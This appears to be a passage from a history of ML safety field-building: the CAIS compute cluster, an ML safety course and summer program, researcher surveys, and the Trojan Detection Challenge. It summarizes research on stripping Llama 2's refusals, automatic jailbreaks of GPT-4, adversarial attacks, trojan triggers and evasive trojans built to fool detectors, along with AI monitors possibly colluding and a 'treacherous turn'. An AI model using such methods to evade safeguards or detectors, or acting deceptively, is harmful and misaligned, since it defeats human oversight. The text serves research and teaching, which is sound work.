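
k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

where p is the probability that things go well and k is the number of nines. A system that works 99% of the time has two nines, and one that works 99.9% of the time has three. Each additional nine makes failure ten times less likely. If catastrophes happen at random at a steady rate, it also makes civilization last ten times longer on average. Hendrycks and Mazeika call this a simplification, but it explains why they valued small improvements that would never amount to a guarantee.

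Their critics worried about systematic failures. A system that behaves well whenever it is being tested could score 99.999% on the test and still be dangerous. Hendrycks and Woodside knew that measures often stop working once someone has a reason to exploit them. They argued that such exploitation does not always end in disaster, because other systems can limit the harm. Companies want profits, for example, but governments stop most of them from murdering their competitors. They proposed several layers of defense, including AI systems that monitor other AI systems, to discourage misbehavior even if no single layer is perfect.

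This approach works only if the defenders keep up with the systems they are watching and don't collude with them. Its proponents considered collusion a serious concern and said they did not expect the approach to restrain a system far more intelligent than all the others. It is therefore most convincing if AI improves gradually and no single system gets far ahead.

They also recommended spreading researchers across many problems, as an investor spreads money across many companies. Another commenter questioned the comparison, arguing that investors accept a lower expected return to avoid large swings, whereas people trying to prevent extinction should want the largest expected reduction in risk. The first few people to join a neglected area may also help each other a great deal, so that each additional person starts to add less only later. The commenter still thought some variety was probably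 worthwhile, because nobody knew which areas would turn out to matter. Safety research was so small in 2022 that it was hard to say how widely to spread people.

### Drawing people into capabilities

Telling talented people that AI may soon transform the world could persuade some of them to build it. Hendrycks and Woodside accepted that any discussion of existential risk might draw attention and investment to AI, and that making systems safer could bring dangerous ones sooner because safer systems are easier to sell. They thought this second effect was small compared with that of working on capabilities directly, and did not think either effect was a good reason to give up on safety or keep the subject among a select few.

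The danger that recruitment will add people to capabilities research depends heavily on who is recruited. A paper on robustness can hardly draw someone into capabilities research if they already build larger and better models, and if they switch topics, capabilities research loses a worker. But a physics student who learns to train language models because of AI risk may later take a job improving them. In this respect, recruiting existing ML researchers is safer than running bootcamps for people new to ML.

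### Testing the arguments on researchers

Much of this debate rested on guesses about what ML researchers thought. In early 2022 Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of AI and the risks from advanced systems. Most of them had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before. Gates presented arguments that AI poses an existential risk and asked for reactions, so the interviews could change researchers' views as well as record them.

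In a 2023 quantitative analysis, Maheen Shermohammed and Gates reported that three quarters of the researchers said at some point that they expected humanity to develop something like AGI eventually, but they were split on whether the main arguments about alignment were valid. Of the 55 who said whether they would work on alignment themselves, 13 were potentially interested. Gates had been less likely to ask people who rejected the arguments, so the share among all 97 researchers was probably lower.

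Nearly all of those 13 said they would need to learn more, or need a specific research question or some incentive to work on it. This fits Hendrycks's view that agreement is of little use without a problem to work on. Some of the researchers who weren't interested first wanted to see examples of the risks in current systems.

Gates contacted the participants again five or six months later. About half (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. These figures are high for a single conversation, but they may overstate its effect. People who agreed to discuss the future of AI were probably more open to the subject than those who ignored the email, and some may have wanted to give an encouraging answer. "Something new" could mean starting a project or just reading a paper. The study also had no comparison group,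 and many researchers' views on AI must have changed during 2022 for other reasons.

Gates and Collin Burns, a doctoral student at Berkeley, then ran a small study of what to give researchers to read. Twenty-eight authors from major ML conferences went through introductory materials on AI safety and rated how much they liked and agreed with each one and how informative it was. They preferred technical pieces by ML researchers for an ML audience. Their favorite was a series of posts on how AI systems change in unexpected ways as they grow, by Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor and coauthor of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. A talk by Joe Carlsmith on power-seeking AI came last.

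The result supports the decision to write overview papers in the language of ML. But with only 28 participants, the exact order of the readings means little, and the readings differed in length, format and subject as well as style. A talk by Gates came second, and some participants may have been too polite to give it a low rating. Someone can also enjoy an article and agree with all of it without changing what they work on.

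In October 2022, Marius Hobbhahn, a doctoral student in Germany, published an account based on more than 100 conversations with academics. He advised starting from a technical problem, such as how to control or interpret AI systems, and working from there, rather than opening with existential risk or alignment. Hendrycks had taken a similar approach in writing. Hobbhahn did not run an experiment, so he could not know how the same person would have reacted to a different opening. His account is better evidence about which approaches keep a conversation going than about how many academics would change their research afterwards.

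In the spring of 2022, Hendrycks, Woodside and several colleagues announced the AI Safety Arguments Competition to find better arguments for taking the risks seriously. It offered $20,000 in prizes for single sentences and short paragraphs that would help persuade ML researchers, technology executives or policymakers. This was an odd project for Hendrycks, who had said he would rather win people over with interesting problems, though researchers presumably need some reason to look at those problems.

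Some readers complained that the competition rewarded arguments for being convincing rather than true, and paid only for arguments on one side. A researcher who later found a flaw in a prizewinning sentence might trust the whole field less. Picking winners also couldn't show which arguments worked on ML researchers. That would have required testing the entries on people who were not already convinced and comparing their reactions, as Gates and Burns did with longer readings later that year.

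## The founding of the Center for AI Safety and free computing for academics, 2022 to 2023

In 2022, Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) to build up safety research within ML. It soon ran a course, several competitions and a conference workshop. Early in 2023 it began giving academics free use of a large cluster of specialized chips, which few of them could have afforded.

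### A nonprofit for the ML community

Cause IQ, which compiles tax information on American nonprofits, gives 2022 as the year the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) was legally formed, but doesn't give a month. CAIS began work the same year. *About Us*, an early CAIS web page for philosophers, listed a NeurIPS workshop, an online course and competitions among its current projects, and the first workshop took place in 2022. CAIS opened its computing cluster later, in February 2023.

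On the early page, CAIS named only Hendrycks as its founder and said that it had grown to fourteen "employees and collaborators," so it may have had fewer than fourteen people on its payroll. The Center for AI Safety's later *About us* page lists Hendrycks as executive and research director and Zhang as co-founder. Zhang, posting on the Effective Altruism Forum as oliver z, advertised for a project manager, an operations manager, a research engineer and a chief of staff. Only one of these four early jobs was in research. Hendrycks already had people to write papers with, but the workshops and competitions needed organizers.

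Zhang described a world in which most ML researchers know the arguments for risks from AI and "a significant proportion" work directly on safety problems. This is close to the one-third of the field that Hendrycks had wanted. In the job notice, CAIS described its mission as promoting "safety and x-risk" among ML researchers. On the page for philosophers, it described its mission as promoting "reliability and safety" and mentioned existential risk only when describing Hendrycks's earlier work. CAIS seems to have discussed extinction more freely with effective altruists than with academics, as Hendrycks had done in 2021.

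The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) became much more open in 2023, when it published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, signed by hundreds of researchers and public figures. *AISN #28* (2023), its newsletter reviewing that year, divides the organization's work into research, field-building and advocacy. By then CAIS had also advised governments and hosted a dozen philosophers for seven months, and ML researchers had become one of several audiences for its work.

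CAIS chose its programs in four steps. It estimated the expected impact of each possible project, tried the most promising ones until it could assess them, and compared the results with its estimates and with other projects. It then expanded the projects that worked and dropped the rest.

Piloting projects is sensible for a new organization that doesn't yet know what will attract researchers, but it favors projects with quick results. CAIS could count the people at a workshop the same day, but no pilot lasts long enough to show whether attendees changed careers. Free computing was easier to assess because CAIS could count users, projects and papers within months.

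### What a large model cost

Researchers train and run neural networks on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations at once. In 2022 one of the most widely used was Nvidia's A100. That March, Nova DasSarma, a systems architect at the AI company Anthropic, discussed universities' shortage of such chips on the 80,000 Hours podcast. She said that some behavior appears only in large language models, and that academics did not have the computers to study it. She added that reinforcement learning was also short of computing power.

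Academics could pay to send questions to a company's model over the internet, but they usually couldn't look inside it or retrain it as they liked. To do that, they needed a model whose parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) they could download, and computers to run it on.

The largest version of Meta's Llama 2, released in July 2023, has 70 billion parameters, which take up 140 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each. An A100 chip has at most 80 gigabytes of memory, so a laboratory needs at least two just to load the model.

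Retraining the whole model takes far more memory. The standard method also has to store how each parameter should change and a running record of earlier changes. A common rule of thumb is 16 bytes per parameter in total, which comes to 1,120 gigabytes, or 14 chips. Since A100s often come in machines of eight, the laboratory would probably need 16.

DasSarma put the price of an A100 at about $24,000. At that price, two would have cost $48,000 and 16 $384,000, not counting the rest of the machines, electricity, cooling and maintenance staff. Her figure was a rough estimate from the year before Llama 2 came out, so the actual price could have been quite different.

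The project itself would use up only a small part of that money. Suppose a student retrains the model ten times, for two days each time:

16 chips × 48 hours × 10 runs = 7,680 chip-hours

If a chip lasts three years and is never idle, its purchase price comes to about 91 cents an hour, so the project uses about $7,000 worth of chips. But a laboratory working alone would have to spend $384,000 on chips to run those 20 days of experiments. It could instead rent them from a cloud company, whose price also covers its other costs and profit. DasSarma said that researchers often couldn't get the machines they wanted from Amazon just before a conference deadline, when everyone else wanted them too.

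Some projects on large models were much cheaper. Pranav Gade, Simon Lermen and two colleagues showed that someone could retrain Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars so that it refused fewer than 1% of harmful requests. Some methods train a small number of new parameters and leave the original ones unchanged, which takes far less memory. But the cost of a successful run doesn't include the failed attempts before it, and even Gade's team used the CAIS cluster.

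In *Center for AI Safety*, a case study by WEKA, which supplied the cluster's storage software, Steven Basart of CAIS argued that researchers should pool their resources instead of each spending millions on equipment. Many universities also lacked the space, power supply or specialized staff for a cluster.

Pooling chips helps because researchers use them unevenly. DasSarma gave a hypothetical example of a researcher with one A100 who runs experiments only 20% of the time, but then wants to run several at once. Without pooling, the researcher has to run them one after another, and the chip is idle for the rest of the month. If many researchers share their chips, each can use a large number for a short time.

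### Hofvarpnir Studios

DasSarma had already started a nonprofit to do this. Her co-founder, Shauna, who also worked at Anthropic, had bought a powerful graphics card, apparently mostly to play a video game. Some friends who did safety research had so little computing power at their own laboratories that they connected to her home computer and ran their experiments on the card. DasSarma and Shauna thought it was ridiculous that no organization was providing computing power to safety researchers.

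They named theirs Hofvarpnir Studios, after a fictional company that builds an AI and quickly loses control of it. DasSarma joked that anyone inspired by the short story to build such an AI would at least have to use another name.

The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, which makes grants to projects that support the movement, helped pay for the first machines. Open Philanthropy then recommended a much larger grant in March 2022, worth $1,443,540 over three years according to *Hofvarpnir Studios*, a grant record from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. The money was to create and maintain a cluster for Jacob Steinhardt's laboratory at Berkeley. Researchers at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) would also use the cluster.

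The grant came to about $481,000 a year. At DasSarma's price, the whole sum would have bought 60 A100s, leaving nothing for the servers to house them or the staff to maintain them. That is a lot of hardware for two groups, but not enough for the whole field.

Hofvarpnir bought new machines, but DasSarma also wanted to connect its system to GPUs that many laboratories already had and used perhaps half the time. If Steinhardt's students needed more chips than they had and some of CHAI's were free, her software would send the extra work there. To make this possible, Hofvarpnir helped researchers package each program with the other software it depended on, so it would run on any of the machines.

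Sharing existing equipment was cheap, but the machines were in different places and had different chips, memory and storage, and the slow connections between sites limited the size of any single experiment. Hofvarpnir also bought parts and assembled them itself at first. One rack was a centimeter narrower than advertised, so a machine didn't fit until the team removed its faceplate. After several such problems, DasSarma decided it would be better to pay a specialist company to assemble future additions. She and her co-founder had full-time jobs and were trying to hire a junior engineer to help run the cluster.

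Hofvarpnir gave free computing only to people with a record of publishing safety research, and made little attempt to recruit anyone else. DasSarma said that, besides the two Berkeley groups, it was working with researchers at the University of Texas at Austin and at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. She did not consider herself an expert on safety and relied on existing users to help decide who else should have access. She thought free computing could influence what researchers chose to study, and hoped eventually to consider people who did only some safety work, but Hofvarpnir was not yet equipped to judge those cases.

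### The CAIS cluster

CAIS opened its cluster in February 2023 and made it available to a much wider group. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Compute Cluster Resources and Documentation* describes 32 identical machines in Oracle's cloud, each with eight A100s, or 256 in total. Buying that many chips at DasSarma's price would have cost about $6.1 million. Each A100 had 80 gigabytes of memory, and the connections between machines were fast enough for many chips to work on one large model. CAIS also had its own staff to run the cluster and help users.

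Researchers applied through an online form. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) wrote in *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster* that the form was primarily for professors, and that others could apply but space was limited. This was almost the reverse of the early training programs, which mostly reached students and people changing careers. Professors who got access could share it with students.

CAIS approved projects rather than people. Its rules, which it may have changed after the launch, appear in the Center for AI Safety's *New Project Approval Form*:

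- The researcher in charge could add up to four collaborators to a project and had to ask CAIS before adding more.
- Access lasted until one of three reviews a year, held soon after the deadlines for ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR. Researchers could ask for one or two periods of about four months and apply for an extension later.
- At each review they had to report on their progress or lose access. In deciding on extensions, CAIS considered both the new proposal and what the team had already produced.
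- There was no limit on the number of chips or hours a project could use, but a single job could run for no more than 48 hours without special permission.
- People in training programs and others early in their careers could get limited access to part of the cluster.

Software scheduled the jobs and gave lower priority to very large ones and to groups that had recently used more than their share, so a group that asked for more chips than it needed waited longer the next time.

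Sharing only partly solved the problem DasSarma had described at Amazon. It works best when people need the chips at different times, but ML researchers all have the same few deadlines. CAIS warned users that they might be unable to reserve chips in the weeks before a deadline.

CAIS referred applicants to *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* and its own course for suitable topics. It was particularly interested in the robustness of language models and in ways to understand how they work internally. It excluded work on general capabilities, including work that made a model safer only by making it more capable overall. In *Pragmatic AI Safety*, Hendrycks had asked researchers to respect this condition, and CAIS could now suspend people who broke it.

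The rule was still hard to apply. *The Reversal Curse*, a paper based on work done on the cluster, showed that a language model trained on statements of the form "A is B" often fails to learn that B is A. This finding is useful for understanding how such models learn, but a company could also treat it as a weakness to fix in its next product. CAIS had to judge each proposal before anyone knew the results.

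### Users and papers

By November 2023, according to the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), around 200 people had received access to the cluster and were working on 63 projects. That is just over three people per project, which fits a professor working with a few students. An earlier count on the CAIS website was about 20 laboratories and 100 researchers. In advertising its software, WEKA credits it with allowing the cluster to grow from an average of 30 users at a time to more than 200. The second figure is doubtful, because CAIS counted around 200 people with access in total, and few of them would have been running experiments at the same time.

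The Center for AI Safety lists 16 of the professors it supported, at universities in the United States, Britain, Germany, Switzerland and South Korea. Nine were assistant professors, the most junior of the usual faculty ranks.

CAIS said the cluster had produced 32 papers by November, although the three it named and the "24 more" it mentioned add up to only 27. They appeared within nine months of the launch, so some of the research had probably begun before its authors had access. Two papers from that year became especially well known:

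- Andy Zou and colleagues found a way to automatically generate text that made GPT-4 and other models ignore their safety training. The *New York Times* covered the result.
- *DecodingTrust*, led by researchers at the University of Illinois, tested GPT models for problems such as bias, leaks of private information and vulnerability to misleading instructions. It won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS.

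CAIS also surveyed the laboratories. 70% of respondents said their project would not have been possible at its current scope without the cluster, and the other 30% said it had significantly sped up their research. CAIS did not say how many laboratories responded, so 70% could mean 14 of the 20 or so laboratories, or seven of ten. Respondents had good reason to be positive, because they were using the cluster for free and had to ask CAIS for any extension.

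The 70% in the first answer may include projects that would have gone ahead on a smaller scale, with the same experiments run on a smaller model or three models tested instead of ten. When CAIS posted its review on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader asked what the organization had spent in 2023, since no one could tell from the results alone whether the money was well used.

### New researchers or better equipment

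Basart told WEKA that CAIS wanted either to get more people working on AI safety or to get more safety work done. The list of papers suggests that the cluster often helped get more safety work done without bringing new people into the field. Some of its users already worked on AI safety, including David Krueger, who had co-written *ARCHES* three years before the cluster opened, and Hendrycks and his colleagues at CAIS, who used it for their own research.

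It is harder to tell whether the cluster influenced the research of David Wagner, a Berkeley professor who had studied computer security since the 1990s. Two of his group's papers were about detecting malicious Android apps and finding security flaws in code. Both fit under systemic safety in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, but a security researcher might well have written them anyway. Wagner and his students also worked with Hendrycks on whether language models follow simple rules, which is much closer to what CAIS hoped academics would study. The cluster may have encouraged that collaboration, or Wagner may have become interested in language models for the same reasons as other researchers.

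Those reasons were strong in 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT the previous November, and researchers were turning to language models. Many would have looked for ways to break the models' safety training even if CAIS had never existed. To separate its influence from the general trend, CAIS could have compared the professors who got access with applicants it had no room for. If both groups moved toward safety at the same rate, the cluster had mainly given the professors better equipment.

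The students whom professors added to their projects were the most likely new recruits. A student in the first years of a doctorate has not yet settled on a specialty, and one whose first successful paper is about attacks on language models has good reason to write a second on a similar topic. In November 2023, most of these students would still have been years from their first job after the doctorate.

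## The ML safety course and the ML Safety Scholars program, 2022

In the summer of 2022, CAIS released a free online course called Introduction to ML Safety, which Hendrycks had worked on for eight months. CAIS tested the course that summer in ML Safety Scholars (MLSS), a program that paid about a hundred students, most of them undergraduates, and began with the basics of ML.

### A course that universities could teach

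CAIS considered AGI Safety Fundamentals the best conceptual overview of AI safety, but no course yet introduced students to experimental safety research in ML. In *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety Course*, CAIS explains that it built its new course like an ordinary university course, with lectures, readings and assignments, so that universities would be more likely to teach it. CAIS also thought most existing introductions suited people who were already unusually open to the idea of existential risk from AI, and anyone trying to recruit more ML researchers could not assume that openness.

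The Center for AI Safety's *Introduction to ML Safety* did assume knowledge of ML. On the course website, the center asks for a solid background in ML and deep learning, and suggests that people without one first take free online courses from MIT and from either the University of Michigan or New York University. A doctoral student in ML could therefore start right away, while many graduates of the Cambridge course would have needed months of preparation.

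The first version of the course had seven sections. The first two reviewed deep learning and introduced hazard analysis, which included ideas from safety engineering such as models of how accidents happen and unprecedented events ("black swans"). The next four covered robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety, the same areas as *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. CAIS postponed a lecture on making models averse to power because there was very little experimental research to teach. The last section set out the general arguments for existential risk and ways to work on safety without speeding up AI progress.

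Five of the assignments involved programming. CAIS left out any research area without an experimental ML component, so the course covers little of the theoretical work that some critics of *Pragmatic AI Safety* wanted to protect.

### Learning to fool a classifier

For one of the programming assignments, students implement methods from research on adversarial attacks. The standard attack, projected gradient descent, reverses the usual way of training a network. During training, a program adjusts the network's parameters to reduce its error on an image. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the image to increase the error:

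new x = x + α × sign(∇L)

Here x is the list of numbers that make up the image, L is the network's error, and ∇L shows how that error would change if each number rose slightly. The sign function keeps only the direction, up or down, so every number moves by the same small amount, α. The attacker repeats the step several times. If a number moves more than a fixed distance from its original value, the attacker moves it back to that limit, which keeps the change hard for a person to see.

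A simplified example shows why such small changes work. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of an image's 3,072 numbers by a weight, adds up the results, and labels the image a cat if the total is above zero. The numbers run from 0 to 1 and the weights have an average size of 0.01. If an attacker moves every number by 0.03 in the most damaging direction, the total falls by

3,072 × 0.01 × 0.03 ≈ 0.92

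A picture that scored 0.5 now scores about −0.42, so the classifier no longer labels it a cat. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 0.02.

The most common defense is to alter every training image with an attack and train the network on the altered copy with the correct label. This is slow because each training step requires a new attack, and it may not protect against kinds of attack absent from training. The lectures also cover certified robustness, which gives a mathematical guarantee about how a network will behave under certain changes to its input.

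A second lecture covers unusual conditions that nobody created deliberately. *Summary of ML Safety Course*, a reader's notes on LessWrong, says that larger models tend to generalize better. That is awkward for a course that also asks students not to speed up general progress.

CAIS connects adversarial robustness to existential risk with the same argument Hendrycks had made in the Alignment Newsletter, that an AI system might exploit weaknesses in the program that scores its behavior. A student who finds this far-fetched has still learned to attack and defend a neural network, which is enough to start an ordinary research project.

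Hendrycks had left most such connections out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* a year earlier, but he stated them openly in the course. The website mentions existential risk in its opening description, and the first lecture previews the possible dangers. CAIS explains that it wants to find Trojans, hidden behaviors that attackers plant in models, mainly because the same methods might detect a "treacherous turn," in which an AI system behaves well until it is strong enough to misbehave. But the full arguments come at the end, after students have worked through the technical problems, and the final assignment encourages students to evaluate the arguments for themselves.

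This order seems sensible for a skeptical ML researcher. ML Safety Scholars students could not provide much evidence of this, because few of them were skeptics or ML researchers.

### A paid summer of ML

CAIS designed ML Safety Scholars for undergraduates who wanted to do experimental safety research one day. Applicants needed to know calculus, some linear algebra or statistics, and how to program, but didn't need ML experience. The program was entirely online and ran for ten weeks, one more than planned.

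Thomas Woodside, Hendrycks's coauthor on *Pragmatic AI Safety*, managed the ML Safety Scholars program and later wrote a long report on it. Because the course materials were all free, he thought the program had to offer things that students studying alone would lack, mainly deadlines, teaching assistants and money. Students who finished received $4,500, or $4,000 if they skipped the final project. This was similar to what undergraduates often got for summer research, and Woodside kept it fairly low so that people who could already do research would not take the course instead of doing research. The FTX Future Fund paid for the program through its regranting scheme.

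The curriculum, *Preparing for ML Safety Scholars*, compressed roughly three weeks of university lectures into each week:

- In weeks one and two, students took an MIT course on the basics of ML, including simple classifiers, regression and gradient descent, the step-by-step method for reducing a model's error. Those who knew this already could take material from a doctoral course at Carnegie Mellon University instead.
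- Weeks three to five covered deep learning, mostly with lectures from the University of Michigan. Students built and trained networks that recognize images, then moved on to language models and reinforcement learning.
- Weeks six to eight were Introduction to ML Safety, at a rate of two or three sections a week.
- Weeks nine and ten were for the optional project.

Students also read and discussed less technical material from the start. In the first week they watched a popular documentary about AI, for which CAIS added $4 to each stipend, and had to investigate one of its claims. In week five, before the safety lectures began, they read Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI. Discussion questions included assessing the claim that deep learning can't be deceptive because it is only a series of mathematical operations, and thinking of a strategy for getting more ML researchers to do safety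 work, along with its pitfalls.

Later readings included arguments for and against working on each safety problem, and students had to choose the strongest and weakest on each side. Even so, Woodside thought the program should have included more counterarguments to the case for AI risk.

The most popular new element, which was Hendrycks's idea, had students summarize and assess published papers. The summaries began in week three with well-known papers on training networks, and from week four students also had to identify a strength or weakness that the authors hadn't mentioned. Many said this made research papers less intimidating, and one graduate described it as "roleplaying as a researcher."

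Teaching assistants held 16 office-hour sessions a week, spread around the clock for students in different time zones, and most students found them useful. The weekly discussions went less well. There were too few assistants to lead small groups, so the assistants moved between online rooms, where some students had their cameras and microphones off. The Cambridge course, by comparison, had one facilitator for every five or six participants. Woodside concluded that he would hold discussions again only if someone could lead them.

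### From 450 applications to 63 graduates

The program attracted over 450 applications even though CAIS announced it only a few weeks before it began, when many students had already made summer plans. CAIS admitted just over 100 people, of whom 63 graduated and 41 (about 40%) dropped out.

The graduates came from 40 universities and colleges, and about half were in the United States. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (CAIS, July 2023) compares several programs and puts the cost of MLSS at $330,000, or about $5,200 per graduate.

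Applicants had to confirm that they would be free for 30 to 40 hours a week. Many assumed this was an exaggeration. In the end 47% of graduates spent more than 30 hours a week on the program, and 78% more than 20. Those who left gave these reasons, sometimes more than one:

| Reason for leaving | Students |
|---|---:|
| Personal, family or health reasons | 13 |
| Wanted to spend time on other things | 12 |
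| Harder or more time-consuming than expected | 8 |
| Had plagiarized | 8 |
| Never submitted the first assignment or got in touch | 4 |
| Work or school | 3 |
| Confusion caused by staff | 2 |
| Unspecified | 6 |

The schedule made the workload worse. Woodside set most deadlines for the Monday a week after the relevant material, as many university courses do. University students have to attend lectures in the meantime, but his students often didn't start a week's work until the following week, and then had everything due on the same day. He extended several deadlines for everyone, canceled one assignment, and eventually let students skip two. About six of the 63 graduates would probably not have finished in time without that last change.

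He was also reluctant at first to grant extensions except for reasons such as illness. In practice he gave extensions to almost everybody who asked, but students who believed the official policy may have left or cheated instead. He later recommended giving students a few late days to use without explanation.

### Plagiarism

Woodside suspected 19 students of plagiarism, nearly a fifth of those admitted. He conceded that he had been naive to assume people involved in effective altruism wouldn't plagiarize. Students without that background were not significantly more likely to do it, but students who struggled with the assignments were.

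At least two students seemed to have enrolled with no interest in the material and a plan to copy all the work, and the program expelled them without a stipend. Others may have copied for less cynical reasons. The program began without a clear written policy, and one student didn't seem to know the rules for programming assignments.

The stipend probably encouraged some of the cheating, but it also let students take part who could not otherwise have given up a summer. Most graduates said they wouldn't have taken part without it, but only five said money was their main motivation. Woodside thought the stipend was easily worth the trouble. He could not know how many applicants would have come for a smaller one, since he asked only people who had accepted $4,500.

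### Why more women left

Woodside tested whether sex, location, earlier courses and several other characteristics predicted who would drop out. Only sex was a significant predictor. Women's odds of dropping out were 5.5 times men's, with an 80% confidence interval of 2.6 to 12.

Odds are the number who leave divided by the number who stay, so 5.5 times the odds does not mean that women were 5.5 times as likely to leave. The percentages in Woodside's report suggest that about 30 women enrolled and 12 graduated. If so, 18 women left (60%), compared with 23 of the other 74 students (31%). The odds were then 18 to 12 for women and 23 to 51 for everyone else, a ratio of about 3.3. Woodside calculated the higher ratio after adjusting for the other characteristics.

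The size of the difference is very uncertain. Researchers more often report a 95% interval, which here would be roughly 1.7 to 18. Woodside also had to guess the sex of many students, because he had asked only graduates to state it.

Women left more often than men for personal, family or health reasons (20% compared with 9%) and after plagiarizing (17% compared with 5%). Each percentage represents only a handful of people. Woodside thought he should have contacted students who were falling behind, especially women, and told them plainly that they could have more time. Some students who left suggested a track with less work. That might also have suited established researchers, who could hardly spare 30 hours a week.

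### What the graduates reported

All 63 graduates filled in an anonymous survey at the end of the program. To collect the stipend, they had to confirm on a separate form, with their names on it, that they had done so. Forty-four said the program had made them think AI safety was a more important problem, and one thought it was less important.

Graduates rated the deep learning weeks among the most useful, and 62% called them "very useful." But those weeks were too fast-paced and took time away from later material. Woodside estimated that students spent about two weeks on ML safety instead of the planned three. He recommended dropping the introductory ML and spending that time on deep learning and safety.

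Among graduates, neither previous ML courses nor AGI Safety Fundamentals predicted grades. The program may have helped beginners catch up. But students had to pass nearly all of the assignments to graduate and could resubmit failed work, so the beginners who struggled most may be missing from the comparison.

The same problem affects the survey as a whole. Graduates were required to answer, so all of them did, but the survey didn't cover the 41 people who left. The share of everyone enrolled who came to think AI safety more important could therefore be anywhere from 42%, if none of those 41 did, to 82%, if all of them did. Woodside acknowledged that the sample was biased toward graduates. He separately asked students who had left for feedback, and much of it was about the workload.

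Missing survey answers can matter even more when few people change careers. Arb Research, a consultancy, assessed AI Safety Camp, a program in which small teams try out safety research. It thought the most reasonable estimate was that the camp had turned 7.9% of participants into safety researchers. If nobody who skipped the survey had changed careers because of the camp, the figure would have been 4 out of 249, or 1.6%.

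Even answers from all the ML Safety Scholars would not have shown how many of them entered AI safety because of the program. To estimate that, CAIS could have contacted both the scholars and the 350 or so applicants it rejected a few years later and compared the two groups. The admitted students were presumably stronger to begin with, so the comparison would have worked best between those who only just got in and those who just missed out.

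Woodside called a later survey of graduates "the real test" and planned one for the spring of 2023, but CAIS doesn't appear to have published any results. CAIS had discontinued MLSS by July 2023, when it estimated the program's value using surveys of practitioners and the judgment of its own staff.

### Training the already interested

90% of graduates of the program had already had contact with effective altruism or AI safety. CAIS had advertised on the Effective Altruism Forum, on LessWrong and through effective altruism groups. About 85% of graduates were undergraduates that fall, and half were in their first or second year. The rest had finished their first degree, but the report doesn't give the number in doctoral programs.

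Graduates who already knew about AI safety were not always firmly committed to it. Two thirds of the graduates had read a book on AI safety, but only 29% had completed AGI Safety Fundamentals or a similar reading group. Someone who has read one book and attended a few meetings could easily end up in an ordinary technology job, and the program could have made a difference to such a person. Students in their first two years were more likely than others to say it had convinced them they were well suited to safety research.

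Others decided that research was not for them. Woodside did not regard this as a failure, since they had spent only a summer finding out. These decisions also mean that graduates' enthusiasm for the program is a poor guide to how many of them would become researchers.

About a quarter of the graduates had already done some ML in a job, but few can have had an established research career to redirect. Like Redwood's bootcamp that January, MLSS mainly taught ML to people who had heard of AI safety, but most of its students were younger and much further from their first research job. A second-year student in 2022 who went on to a doctorate would probably not finish it until about 2030.

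The safety course better suited the researchers Hendrycks wanted to reach. That fall, CAIS offered an eight-week version to students who already knew deep learning, according to *Announcing an Empirical AI Safety Program*. Established researchers could also watch the lectures without applying, which made the course easy to try but left CAIS with no record of whom the course had persuaded.

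## Prizes, competitions and the NeurIPS workshop, 2022

In 2022, CAIS and other groups announced about $1.6 million in prizes for technical research on ML safety. Researchers had to submit work to win a prize, whereas they could watch CAIS's lectures without telling anyone. CAIS also ran a workshop at that year's NeurIPS, and people interested in AI safety met at two smaller events during the conference.

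### What a prize pays for

A prize sponsor pays for research after it succeeds, so unlike a grantmaker, it doesn't have to guess which applicants are capable. Entrants who don't win go unpaid for their work. The organizers do much of the preparation: they define a task, build a dataset, choose a score, and keep some of the answers secret so that entrants can't simply fit their methods to the test. This lets researchers start right away, when they might otherwise have spent months turning a vague concern into an experiment.

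Prize money seldom covers the work of entering a competition. The Trojan Detection Challenge, which Mantas Mazeika, Hendrycks and several colleagues ran at NeurIPS 2022, offered $50,000, and 70 teams submitted entries. The average of about $700 per team is roughly a week's pay for one American doctoral student. Most entrants must also have wanted a publication, a high ranking or a chance to test an existing method. Prizes therefore attract researchers already working on similar problems more easily than those who would have to start from scratch.

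### Networks with a hidden trigger

Suppose a company downloads a network that classifies traffic signs, and an attacker has planted a trojan in it. The network classifies ordinary signs correctly, but it labels any image containing a certain small patch of pixels, called the trigger, as "speed limit 80." The company's tests won't reveal the trojan because none of its test images contain the trigger.

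Contestants had to find trojans by examining neural networks themselves, without seeing any image that contained the trigger. Each item in the dataset was therefore an entire network. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) reports that the organizers trained 8,000 networks, totaling more than 60 gigabytes. The networks recognized handwritten digits, traffic signs or small photographs of everyday things.

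Existing detectors often scored above 90% on standard trojans, so the organizers made their trojans harder to detect. They started from a clean network rather than training a trojaned one from scratch, and kept the altered version as similar as they could to other clean networks. They also trained it to behave normally when it saw a pattern other than its trigger.

The competition had four tracks and a final round. For detection, the organizers used the same kind of score as the anomaly-detection graph in *Pragmatic AI Safety*, so guessing would again get 50%. For the track on locating the trigger, the organizers divided the area shared by the predicted and true patches by the total area that the two covered. If each patch has 25 pixels and they share 11, the score is

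11 / (25 + 25 − 11) ≈ 28%

In the evasive trojans track, contestants played the attacker. Each team trained 200 networks that gave the attacker's chosen answer more than 97% of the time when the trigger was present. The organizers then ran three detectors on the networks and recorded the highest detection score, which the team tried to minimize.

*Prizes*, a page on the competition's website, lists the first prizes in the table below. Mazeika and his colleagues supplied the baselines, which are the results of methods that existed before the competition or that the organizers had developed.

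| Track | Task | First prize | Best baseline | Winner |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Detection | Tell trojaned networks from clean ones | $10,000 | 73.7% | 99.98% |
| Target label | Name the answer that the trigger produces | $5,000 | 55.7% | 98.6% |
| Trigger synthesis | Locate the trigger patch | $5,000 | 6.6% | 28.4% |
| Evasive trojans | Build trojans that detectors miss (lower is better) | $5,000 | 73.9% | 49.3% |
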